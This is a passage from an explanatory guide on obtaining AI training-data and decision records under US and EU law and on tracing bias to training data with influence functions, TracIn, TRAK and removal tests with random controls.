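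xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law in December 2025. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, it relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. It argues that the law is too vague and makes it hand over valuable data without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports.

On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). That ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the state's attorney general replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it helps consumers choose between AI products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).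 CAIDP, an advocacy group, expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)).

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template requires the names of large public datasets and, for most companies, a list of the top 10% of scraped websites by volume of content. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

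Such a list can suggest what to test. In experiments by Yahia and colleagues, leaving out Reddit text brought models' gender scores closer to neutral, so an investigator who sees Reddit on the list has reason to check whether it contributed to a gender bias. But the list doesn't show how much Reddit text remained after filtering or what the model learned from it, and an outsider can't retrain a commercial model without that text to measure its effect.

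### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits.

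Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems' impact. The new law drops these duties and requires notices and explanations instead, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). This is a significant loss for accusers, because impact assessments are among the records most likely to mention a disparity, and the new law doesn't require anyone to test for one.

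Developers must describe the "categories" of training data to deployers, "to the extent known", and tell them about the tool's known limitations and important updates. In the hospital example, "CVs and employment histories" might be enough to describe the data. Developers must keep version identifiers, change logs and update notices for at least three years. Deployers must keep records that demonstrate compliance for the same period, but the law doesn't specifically mention a log of every applicant's score.

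A person who gets an adverse decision must receive a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days. They can then ask for the tool's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The version number may be the most useful of these to an investigator, because it identifies the model to test. The person can correct false data and request a human review where this is commercially reasonable, but has no right to have the score itself corrected.

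These rights have large exceptions. A deployer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The law also excludes advertising, so it would not have helped the people who challenged Facebook's job adverts. Another exclusion, for activities related to fraud-prevention technology, might apply to a benefit-fraud model like DWP's.

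Another part of the law may make more records available, because it gives developers and deployers a reason to keep records that show the other was responsible. In a discrimination case under state law, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own acts.

xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 act too. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a court order in that case also bars enforcement of any replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the new law's starting date.

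### Records kept for courts and regulators

Since 1 October 2025, California's employment rules have required employers to keep the records an accuser needs most, the data from automated decision systems, for at least four years. This includes the data that goes into a system, the results, and any data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. With these records, an investigator could measure a disparity and rerun the hospital's applications with a different cut-off. The rules probably don't cover the general training data behind a tool that a developer sells to everyone.

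A court or the state's civil-rights agency has to demand this data, so a rejected applicant can't get it just by asking. The rules also make an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test. Developers may be answerable too. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* notes that the state's discrimination law may treat them as the employer's agents.

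The EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to document where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, which biases they looked for, and why they made the main design choices. These systems include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must keep the documentation for ten years. Regulators can demand it and, where necessary, the training data. Equality bodies can also demand the documentation and, if it isn't enough, ask a regulator to organise a test of the system.

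The high-risk list includes targeted job advertising, which Colorado's law leaves out. In a case like the one against Facebook, an equality body could therefore ask how the developer trained the algorithm, instead of relying on an unexplained gap in who saw the ads.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, so anyone relying on them will need to check which date is in force. Logs may also be deleted before a complaint is decided. Deployers have to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months unless another law requires longer, while France's equality body took more than two years to rule on the Facebook complaint.

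### A person's right to their own data in Europe

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them and for any available information about where that data came from. If a computer alone made an important decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it.

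In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that a customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach the result of an automated credit check. A mobile-phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month after the check. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

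Such an explanation can work like a paired test on one person. If the hospital told a 55-year-old applicant that she would have passed with a graduation year of 2012 instead of 1992, she would have good evidence that the tool uses a proxy for age. But the judgment doesn't let her choose which input the hospital varies, and the explanation wouldn't show how often this happens to other applicants or why the model learned to use graduation year.

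The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A customer can therefore get a decision on the secrecy claim without first seeing the information.

The right of access may become harder to use. The Commission's November 2025 proposals would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer might use such a rule against applicants who are collecting evidence of discrimination.

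### Kistler v. Eightfold

The United States has no general equivalent of this right, but two job applicants argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 provides one for hiring scores. The act lets people see and dispute the reports that credit bureaus and background-check companies sell about them.

In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that the hiring platform Eightfold sells similar reports. They say Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications. They also allege that the scores draw on applicants' own material, employers' records and online sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. The plaintiffs don't have to prove bias, because their claim is that applicants had no chance to see or correct the reports.

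According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the act applies if Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", its scores are "consumer reports", and employers use them for employment purposes. Much of the argument is about whether Eightfold is such an agency, meaning a company that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others.

Eightfold says it isn't a reporting agency. *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company describes its product as software that employers use internally to analyse information that people provide. Polenberg, a lawyer who represents businesses, supports this view in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), arguing that a company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal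 data in it. The employer decides whom to assess and what to do with the result.

This comparison is persuasive for a tool that reads only the CVs an employer has received, but much less so if Eightfold adds information it gathered elsewhere, as the complaint alleges. Polenberg's first question for the court is who collected and analysed the information, and answering it will require evidence about how the product works.

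The complaint also cites 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under which a company could be "assembling" information if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs will have to rely mainly on the act itself.

*AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (Akin, 2026) reports that the case has moved to federal court, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described it as still testing the theory on 1 October. If the plaintiffs win, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also ask Eightfold for their file and its sources, and dispute mistakes. They could then discover that the tool had confused them with someone else or used data they never supplied.

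Applicants could pool their files to look for a disparity, which a single file can't show, though those who volunteer may differ from other applicants. They might also have trouble getting their scores directly from Eightfold, because the act doesn't require agencies to include "risk scores or predictors" when they answer a request for a file.

### Why developers withhold records

Developers most often object that the records are trade secrets. xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It adds that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data. CAIDP replies that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply with California's training data law.

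Other developers are willing to publish a summary, which is a good argument against xAI's position on AB 2013 but not an argument for publishing everything. A competitor could save a great deal of work by copying a developer's filters and data mix, which are also among the records that would help most in tracing a disparity. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control too much of what the public can learn about these systems. But for a particular accusation, it may be enough for one independent expert to see the records.

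Decision logs and training data contain information about people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Their privacy is a better reason to limit access to the records than to refuse it. A developer can replace names with codes, or have the expert work on the developer's computers. It shouldn't delete ages or other protected attributes, because the expert needs them to measure the disparity.

Operators of fraud-detection systems worry that people who know the inputs will learn to avoid detection. Colorado's law lets companies withhold information if disclosing it would compromise a fraud-prevention programme that the law requires. The risk of evasion is a fair reason to keep inputs and cut-offs from the public, but not to hide results by group. DWP, for example, published its referral rates by age and nationality and kept its model running.

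Developers also have a reason to withhold a detailed list of sources because it can help copyright owners sue them, though they are less likely to give this reason. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, counts the discovery of copyright problems among the benefits of disclosure. In a bias case, a court can address this concern by limiting who sees the list and forbidding them to use it outside the case.

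### Making a request

It is better for an applicant to start with the decision than to request "all training data", which the deployer may well refuse to provide and which, for a language model, might be too large to use. The applicant can ask the deployer for the date, the tool's name and version, the inputs, the score, the cut-off, and whether a person reviewed the application. Even where no law entitles the applicant to an answer, the request puts the deployer on notice that these records matter.

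The applicant should also ask the deployer and developer, in writing and as early as possible, to preserve the logs and the version of the model that made the decision. Otherwise the logs may be gone before a regulator or court demands them, and nobody will be able to rerun the old model.

An investigator can often avoid an argument over trade secrets by asking for counts. In the hospital example, the developer could report how many CVs each filter removed, broken down by length of career. That would show how the two-page limit affected people with long careers without revealing the rest of the developer's method. If the developer still refuses, discovery in a US lawsuit can compel it to produce records, though legal privilege and disputes over who controls customers' data can limit what it hands over.

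## Tracing a disparity to the training data

An investigator who has the training data can look for the source of a disparity in three ways. The weakest is to compare patterns in the data with the model's behaviour. A stronger method, attribution, estimates how much each training example contributed to that behaviour. The strongest is a removal test, because the investigator retrains the model without the suspect data and measures the disparity again.

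### Comparing the data with the model's behaviour

Image models learn from captioned pictures on the web. Researchers had long suspected that these models pick up gender stereotypes from the pictures, but couldn't check because the datasets don't record who appears in them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) added this information to a public dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures.

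The team first ran a detection program that drew about 277 million boxes around people. They then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones for boxes that small. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million pictures.

To label the boxes, the team had three AI models sort a sample of 3 million into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". It kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labelled identically, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. The classifier then labelled the whole dataset. The team used a similar process to label race and ethnicity.

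The gender classifier agreed with the three models on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but this figure is inflated because the team had selected boxes on which the models agreed. On two other annotated datasets, the classifier scored 95% and 90%. Two people also checked 648 pictures and found that the classifier never confused men with women, but sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when they saw no clear sign of one.

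The race labels are less certain. The classifier agreed with the human checkers about as well as the checkers agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All these labels are based on how people look to others, not on how they describe themselves.

The labels let Girrbach and colleagues compare the data with models. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

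They then measured how strongly models linked the same words with women. CLIP rates how well a text fits a picture, so the team compared each word's fit with pictures of women and with pictures of men. Stable Diffusion makes pictures from text, so the team generated 100 pictures for each word and counted the women.

A straight line fitted to the results predicted most of the variation between words. The share it accounted for, $R^2$, was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on the test pictures, and 0.63 or 0.64 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so its figures rely on the assumption that the two collections are alike. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures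 of people who weren't white.

These figures don't mean that the data caused 60–70% of the bias. An invented example with three image generators shows why:

| Word in the caption | Women in the training pictures | Women drawn by model 1 | Women drawn by model 2 | Women drawn by model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Client | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Singer | 60% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

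In all three cases a straight line fits the points perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1. But model 2 doubles every difference between the words, and model 3 draws too few women for every word. The training pictures alone don't explain either fault. $R^2$ measures how well the data predict which words produce more pictures of women, and a model can exaggerate or shift that pattern without lowering $R^2$.

A model's bias about a word may also come from pictures that don't match the word. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that links pilots with men. Even if half the pilots in its training data were women, the model might still make that link because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men in other pictures.

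To test this kind of explanation, the team trained over 150 CLIP models, some on ordinary data and some on rebalanced data. Removing the link between gender and occupation from the data weakened the same link in the models. The data therefore caused at least part of the bias, but balancing it was not enough to make the models behave fairly in use. The team also tried removing the links between gender and proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This made models less likely to assume that a picture with no sign of gender showed a man, but it made gender harder to separate from occupation, probably because the balancing method couldn't meet all the conditions at once.

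A comparison is most useful for choosing what to test next. It can also rule out a simple explanation, as Gadhia and colleagues did with the small surplus of female words in OLMo 3's post-training data.

### How an influence function works

The first step in attribution is to ask how the model would differ without a particular training example. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show this, but a dataset with a million examples would need a million training runs. An influence function estimates the difference from a single trained model. Statisticians have used the method since about 1980, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

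Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss on a training example $z$, which is a measure of how wrong the model is about that example. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$.
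2. At the lowest point of a smooth curve, the slope is zero. Writing $\nabla$ for the slope with respect to the parameters, the new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
3. Because $\epsilon$ is small, the new parameters differ from the old ones by only a small amount $\Delta$. The slope of $R$ was zero at the old parameters. Moving by $\Delta$ changes it by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how fast the slope changes in each direction. This gives $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$.
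4. Solve for the change in the parameters: $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
5. Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$.

The parameters without $z$ therefore differ from the original ones by about

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The slope $\nabla L$ measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ measures how easily they move. If the other examples hold a parameter in place, removing one example barely changes it.

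The formula can be checked by hand on a model that predicts the same salary for everyone and has a loss of half the squared error. Its best prediction is the average salary, and its Hessian is 1. Ten employees earn £50,000 on average, and two of them earn £95,000 each. The formula gives an estimated fall in the prediction of £4,500 if one of those two is removed, which is a tenth of the difference between £95,000 and £50,000. The true fall is £5,000, because the remaining nine salaries average £45,000.

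The estimate gets worse when the investigator removes both high earners. Adding their two influences gives a fall of £9,000, but the average of the other eight salaries is £11,250 lower, at £38,750. The error has grown from 10% of the true change to 20%. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a whole group can move the parameters too far for the approximation in step 3. Their proposed correction brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. The problem matters for bias accusations because they usually concern many records, such as all the ratings from one office.

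The derivation also assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang tested the method on a simple handwritten-digit classifier that meets these conditions. They retrained the classifier without each of the 500 most influential examples in turn, and the actual changes closely matched the estimates.

Influence functions often predict the behaviour of neural networks poorly, because these networks break the method's assumptions. The method doesn't work for random forests, which combine many decision trees, because a tree splits people into branches and has no slope to measure. *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) instead presents FairDebugger, a system that updates the trees as if the chosen records had never been in the data. This takes less computation than growing a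 new forest. An investigator therefore needs to find out what kind of model a hiring or lending tool uses before choosing a method.

### From one prediction to a gap between groups

Influence functions were first used to explain single predictions, such as why a classifier misread one digit. An accuser wants to explain a gap between groups. Let $F(\theta)$ be the gap in dispute, for instance the selection rate of group A minus that of group B on a set of test applications. The change in the gap is roughly its slope multiplied by the change in the parameters:

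$$F(\hat\theta_{-z}) - F(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

If group A is ahead and the result is negative, removing $z$ would shrink the gap. An investigator can do this calculation for every training record and total the results by manager, year or data source.

Selection rates are difficult to use because they change in jumps. A tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the slope of $F$ is zero almost everywhere. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, and Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, solve this by replacing the yes-or-no decisions with a smooth quantity. Yao and Liu, for example, compare the groups' average scores.

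The gap in average scores can be a misleading substitute for the gap in selection rates. If a tool selects for interview everyone who scores above 70, raising many group B applicants from 20 to 40 narrows the gap in average scores but doesn't get anyone an interview. An expert who uses average scores to find suspect records should still report what happens to the selection rates.

Yao and Liu also estimate the effect of changing a record instead of deleting it. They replace the slope for the original record with the difference between the slopes for the original and changed versions. In a hiring case, an investigator could estimate how the gap would change if one manager had given women higher ratings. Changing only the ratings points to a more specific fault than deleting the records, which also removes the women's CVs.

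The result of changing the person's group is harder to interpret, because if the woman in a record had been a man, other parts of the CV might have been different too. Yao and Liu train another model to predict those differences, so their result depends on how accurate the predictions are. They say that their method doesn't meet the strict standards of causal inference.

### TracIn and TRAK

Two later methods try to make attribution work on neural networks. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces one of them, TracIn, which follows the model through training instead of starting from the finished parameters. At each step, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the current example. That example gets a positive score if the adjustment also reduces the loss on a test case, and a negative score if it increases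 that loss.

Replaying every step would take too long, so the practical version uses only the checkpoints that the developer saved. Write $\theta_k$ for the parameters at checkpoint $k$, and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The score of a training example $z$ for a test case $z'$ is

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla L(z,\theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z',\theta_k).$$

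The product is large when both examples pull the parameters strongly in the same direction. An investigator can study a disparity by replacing the slope for the test case with the slope of the smoothed gap between groups. The method needs no Hessian, but it needs the checkpoints, which is a reason to ask the developer to keep them along with the final model.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of a set of training images. When they ranked the images by TracIn score, the first fifth of the list contained over 80% of the wrong labels. Two other methods, including influence functions, placed fewer than half in the first fifth. But finding planted mistakes is easier than explaining a disparity, because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

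The choice of checkpoints affects the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting AI models, warns that using only some of them may make the estimates less accurate. In the test with wrong labels, an early checkpoint mostly exposed mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one exposed mislabelled trucks. An expert who reports scores from one checkpoint may have missed what the model learned at other times.

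TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, works in four steps:

1. Treat the network as if it were a simple linear model near its final parameters. Each training example then becomes a list of slopes, one for each parameter.
2. Shorten these lists by random projection, which mixes millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly keeping the similarities between examples.
3. Apply a standard formula for simple models to estimate the effect of leaving out each example.
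4. Repeat this for several trained models and average the results, which reduces the effect of chance.

Park and colleagues also propose a better test of attribution methods than whether the top examples seem relevant. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and check whether a method's scores predict how the model's outputs change. On two standard tasks, TRAK did about as well as a method that trains thousands of models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. Influence functions did much worse.

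Even so, TRAK's ranking of examples is unreliable. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, found that the first two steps can introduce large errors. TRAK still separates high-influence examples from low-influence ones. An expert could use it to find a few hundred suspect records, but shouldn't claim that the third record on the list matters more than the thirtieth. The paper's main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas large neural networks often have more.

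### Removal tests and responsibility

A removal test replaces these estimates with an experiment. Pradhan and colleagues built a system called Gopher that looks for slices of training data behind a disparity. It defines the responsibility of a slice $S$ as

$$\text{responsibility}(S) = \frac{\text{gap before removal} - \text{gap after removal}}{\text{gap before removal}}.$$

A responsibility of 0 means removing the slice leaves the gap unchanged, 1 means removing it closes the gap, and a negative value means removing it widens the gap.

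Gopher describes each slice in words that people can check, such as "women aged 45 or over". It starts with slices defined by one trait and combines them into narrower ones, ignoring any that cover too little of the data. To save time, it uses influence functions to estimate the effect of removing each slice. It then ranks the slices by responsibility divided by the share of the data removed. Without this adjustment for size, the entire dataset would rank highest, because a model trained on no data could only guess at random and would treat everyone alike.

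A well-known example comes from the Adult dataset, which gives household income for married people. Pradhan and colleagues found that removing married people, about 47% of the records, almost eliminated the gap between men and women in the model's predictions. A married person's record can include their spouse's pay, and the dataset contains more married men than married women, so a model trained on it learns to associate being a man with a high income.

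The removal test showed that the married people's records mattered, but only the provenance record, which describes how the dataset measured income, could explain why. A developer who knows the reason can look for individual incomes instead of discarding half the data.

An expert can't use responsibilities to divide the blame between data suppliers as shares of a total, because the effect of removing one slice of the data depends on what else is in it. Pradhan and colleagues studied a gap between older and younger people in a dataset of German bank customers. Removing women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the records, cut the gap by 55.2%. Removing two other slices separately cut it by 35.8% and 14.8%. The three figures add up to more than 100%.

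The records in a slice with high responsibility may still be accurate, so the investigator has to check them. Most of the older customers in the removed slices had good credit ratings, and some may have deserved them. If so, removing their records would narrow the gap by taking accurate information out of the training data.

### Why a removal test needs random controls

Removing any slice of the training data can change a model, because it leaves less data and requires a new training run. The result of removing a suspect slice therefore means little until the investigator has compared it with the results of removing other slices of the same size.

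Take the screening tool that advanced 30% of group A and 21% of group B, a gap of 0.09. An investigator suspects the ratings from one office, which make up 6% of the training records. After retraining without them, the gap falls to 0.05, but it also falls to 0.08 on average when the investigator removes random slices of equal size:

| Records removed | Gap after retraining | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
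| None | 0.09 | – |
| The suspect office's ratings | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Random slices of equal size | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Reporting only the 0.44 would exaggerate the office's effect, because removing any 6% of the data has a responsibility of 0.11. The gaps left by the two removals differ by 0.03, a third of the original gap.

One random slice isn't enough for comparison, because it might be unusual. If removing the suspect slice leaves a smaller gap than removing any of 19 random slices, the result is significant at the usual 5% level, because a slice with nothing special about it would do this only one time in 20. This works only if the investigator named the slice beforehand, since at least one of 100 offices would probably produce such a result by chance.

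The random slices should also resemble the suspect slice in ways that aren't under suspicion. If most of the office's ratings concern group B, removing them leaves the model with less information about group B, whether or not the ratings were biased. Removing random slices with the same mix of groups would have the same effect, so any remaining difference between the suspect and random removals is more likely to come from the ratings themselves. The investigator should use the same random seeds for each removal.

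If retraining raises everyone's scores, a fixed cut-off of 70 will let more people through, and the gap may shrink even though the model ranks the groups as before. Choosing a new cut-off that advances the same total number of people avoids this problem.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a matched control in a similar experiment on small language models. For each sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the training text about 59% larger. Because the extra text might itself have changed the model, they also trained a model on text with an equal number of duplicated random sentences added instead. The swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly, so the reduction came from the gender balance and not just the extra text. Both additions slowed the model's learning at first.

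### Checking attribution against removal

Attribution takes much less computation than removal, so investigators usually want to use it to choose which examples to remove. This makes sense only if high-scoring examples have large effects. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, tested whether they do, in a setting where the history of every training example was known.

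One study examined a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model trains on thousands of artificial prediction tasks and can then make predictions from real tables that were not in its training data. The researchers generated 5,000 of these tasks and recorded how they made each one. Some had missing values, for example, and others contained a "shortcut", a misleading clue that seems to predict the answer.

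The team used influence functions to score each task for its contribution to the model's performance on 22 real datasets. It then removed the top 5% of tasks (250) and retrained the model from scratch for the same number of steps. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Removing the top-scoring tasks lowered average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing random sets of 250 tasks lowered it by only 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four sets, and removing the lowest-scoring tasks raised it by 0.003. The scores therefore identified tasks that mattered more than most. The result was less clear when the team removed 10% of the tasks. Removing the top-scoring tasks then lowered the average by 0.012, compared with 0.004 for random tasks.

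Bouadi and colleagues then compared four methods. They checked whether each one's top scorers had large effects, and also whether those top scorers contained the expected kind of task. When the team tested how the model handled shortcuts, for instance, tasks with shortcuts should have been over-represented among the top scorers:

| Method | Extra loss from removing its top 10% instead of random tasks | Shortcut tasks in its top 5%, compared with the whole dataset | Extra loss when removing only shortcut tasks |
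|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 1.60 times as common | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 1.81 times as common | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 1.10 times as common | 0.008 |
| Similarity between examples | −0.005 | Equally common | −0.002 |

TracIn was best at finding tasks with the matching history, but influence functions were best at finding tasks whose removal changed the model. An expert in a bias case could wrongly assume that the records that look most relevant are also the ones that most affect the disparity. Suppose an attribution method gives high scores to ratings from a manager already known to be prejudiced. The result would look convincing, but removing other records might change the disparity more.

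The poor result for similarity matters because similarity is the easiest method to explain to a court. Training records that resemble a rejected applicant's CV may have had little to do with the rejection.

The study is limited as evidence about bias because it tested small tabular models trained on artificial data and mostly measured accuracy instead of gaps between groups. The differences for TracIn and TRAK in the first column are also smaller than the variation between random removals in the 5% test. Influence functions did best in this study but poorly in the tests by Park and colleagues, so no method is reliable enough for an expert to use without checking it on the model in dispute. A reasonable check would be to remove high-scoring records and random records a few times each and compare the effects.

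### Why retraining is expensive

When a hiring tool uses a simple model and a few thousand records, an investigator can quickly retrain the model many times, so there is no good reason to stop at attribution. Gopher's estimates were up to 10,000 times faster than retraining, but that speed matters mainly when an investigator wants to search thousands of slices. The investigator can then test each of the last few suspect slices by removing it and retraining the model. On the Adult dataset, the estimates for a neural network were well below the true effects, so skipping this test would have understated the role of the suspect slices.

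Language models take much more computing time to train. Trhlik and colleagues put the training time for one model like BERT, an older and fairly simple language model, at over 500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). A removal test that trains the original model, one model without the suspect slice and 19 models that each leave out a random slice would need 21 training runs, or more than 10,000 GPU-hours. Today's chatbots are far larger, and outsiders are unlikely to retrain one even once.

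Using smaller models takes less compute. Trhlik and colleagues trained theirs on about 100 million words, using just over 30 GPU-hours each. Across several methods of reducing bias, the changes in the small model's bias and performance closely matched those in BERT, with a correlation of 0.98. An investigator could run all 21 versions in under 700 GPU-hours. But a small model that matches BERT may not match a modern chatbot, so a developer could fairly object that the test used the wrong model. The developer is also best placed to answer this objection, by running the test on a larger model.

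### When examples can replace each other

A removal test can miss a cause when the model can learn the same thing from other data. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies is likely to have no effect, even if the copies together are influential. The same can happen when a whole slice of the training data is removed.

Suppose two offices both gave group B unfairly low ratings. Removing either office's ratings alone leaves the gap at 0.09, because the model learns the same pattern from the other's. Removing both sets of ratings reduces the gap to 0.03. Each office's responsibility is therefore 0 individually, but their combined responsibility is 0.67. A developer who tested each office separately could truthfully report that neither one caused the gap.

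An investigator who suspects a common cause should therefore remove every record that shares it, such as all ratings made under the same instructions. Grouping records also makes attribution slightly more stable. When Bouadi and colleagues repeated their scoring under different conditions, the average correlation between influence-function rankings was 0.85 for individual tasks and 0.91 when they summed the scores for each type of task.

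### When a model has several stages of training

The influence formula assumes that the final parameters minimise the average loss on a single dataset. A chatbot's parameters don't, because post-training changes them after the model has learned from web text. The slope of the loss on the web text is then no longer zero, so step 3 of the derivation fails.

Removal tests can be applied to several stages of training, but the investigator has to choose which stage to test. Removing examples from post-training leaves any stereotypes from pre-training in place. To remove web text, the investigator must repeat pre-training and every later stage. This takes more compute, but it may be the relevant test for the stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues saw emerge early in pre-training.

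The order of training data can also affect some biases and not others. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched between ordinary and balanced data during training, the models' general preference for men or women depended heavily on the data they saw last, even if it made up only 10% of the training. The link between gender and occupation depended instead on how long the models trained on balanced data, whether that came first or last. An investigator who removes a slice of data from the final stage might therefore see one bias disappear and another barely change.

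### When the data are missing

All these methods need the training data, some of which may no longer exist. LAION-400M is a list of links to pictures on other websites. By September 2022, when Girrbach and colleagues downloaded the pictures, about 9% were unavailable. A loss of that size probably made little difference to their averages, but it could matter a great deal if the missing pictures all came from one website under suspicion.

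A disparity can also result from missing training data. The smile detector, for instance, was trained on too few pictures of women, so there is no harmful subset of the data to remove. Deleting pictures of men might narrow the gap, but only by making the detector worse for men. The proper test is to add pictures of women and retrain. Garima and colleagues note that TracIn can also score examples that weren't in the training data, so an investigator could first estimate which new pictures would help most.

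Sometimes the developer collected the data and then removed them from the training set. If the developer in the hospital example kept copies of the long CVs it filtered out, it can put them back, retrain the model and see whether older applicants do better. It should also do a separate run with the same number of extra short CVs instead, to check that the improvement doesn't just come from having more data. If the long CVs are gone, the filtering rule and a count of what it removed may be the only evidence left, and neither can show how much of the disparity the filter caused.

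## Separating data from design choices, later training and chance

A removal test can show that certain training records contribute to a disparity, but the disparity may also depend on what the developer trained the model to predict, where the cut-off is, or which instructions the model received after training. To separate these causes from the data, an investigator changes one of them, keeps everything else the same, and measures the disparity again.

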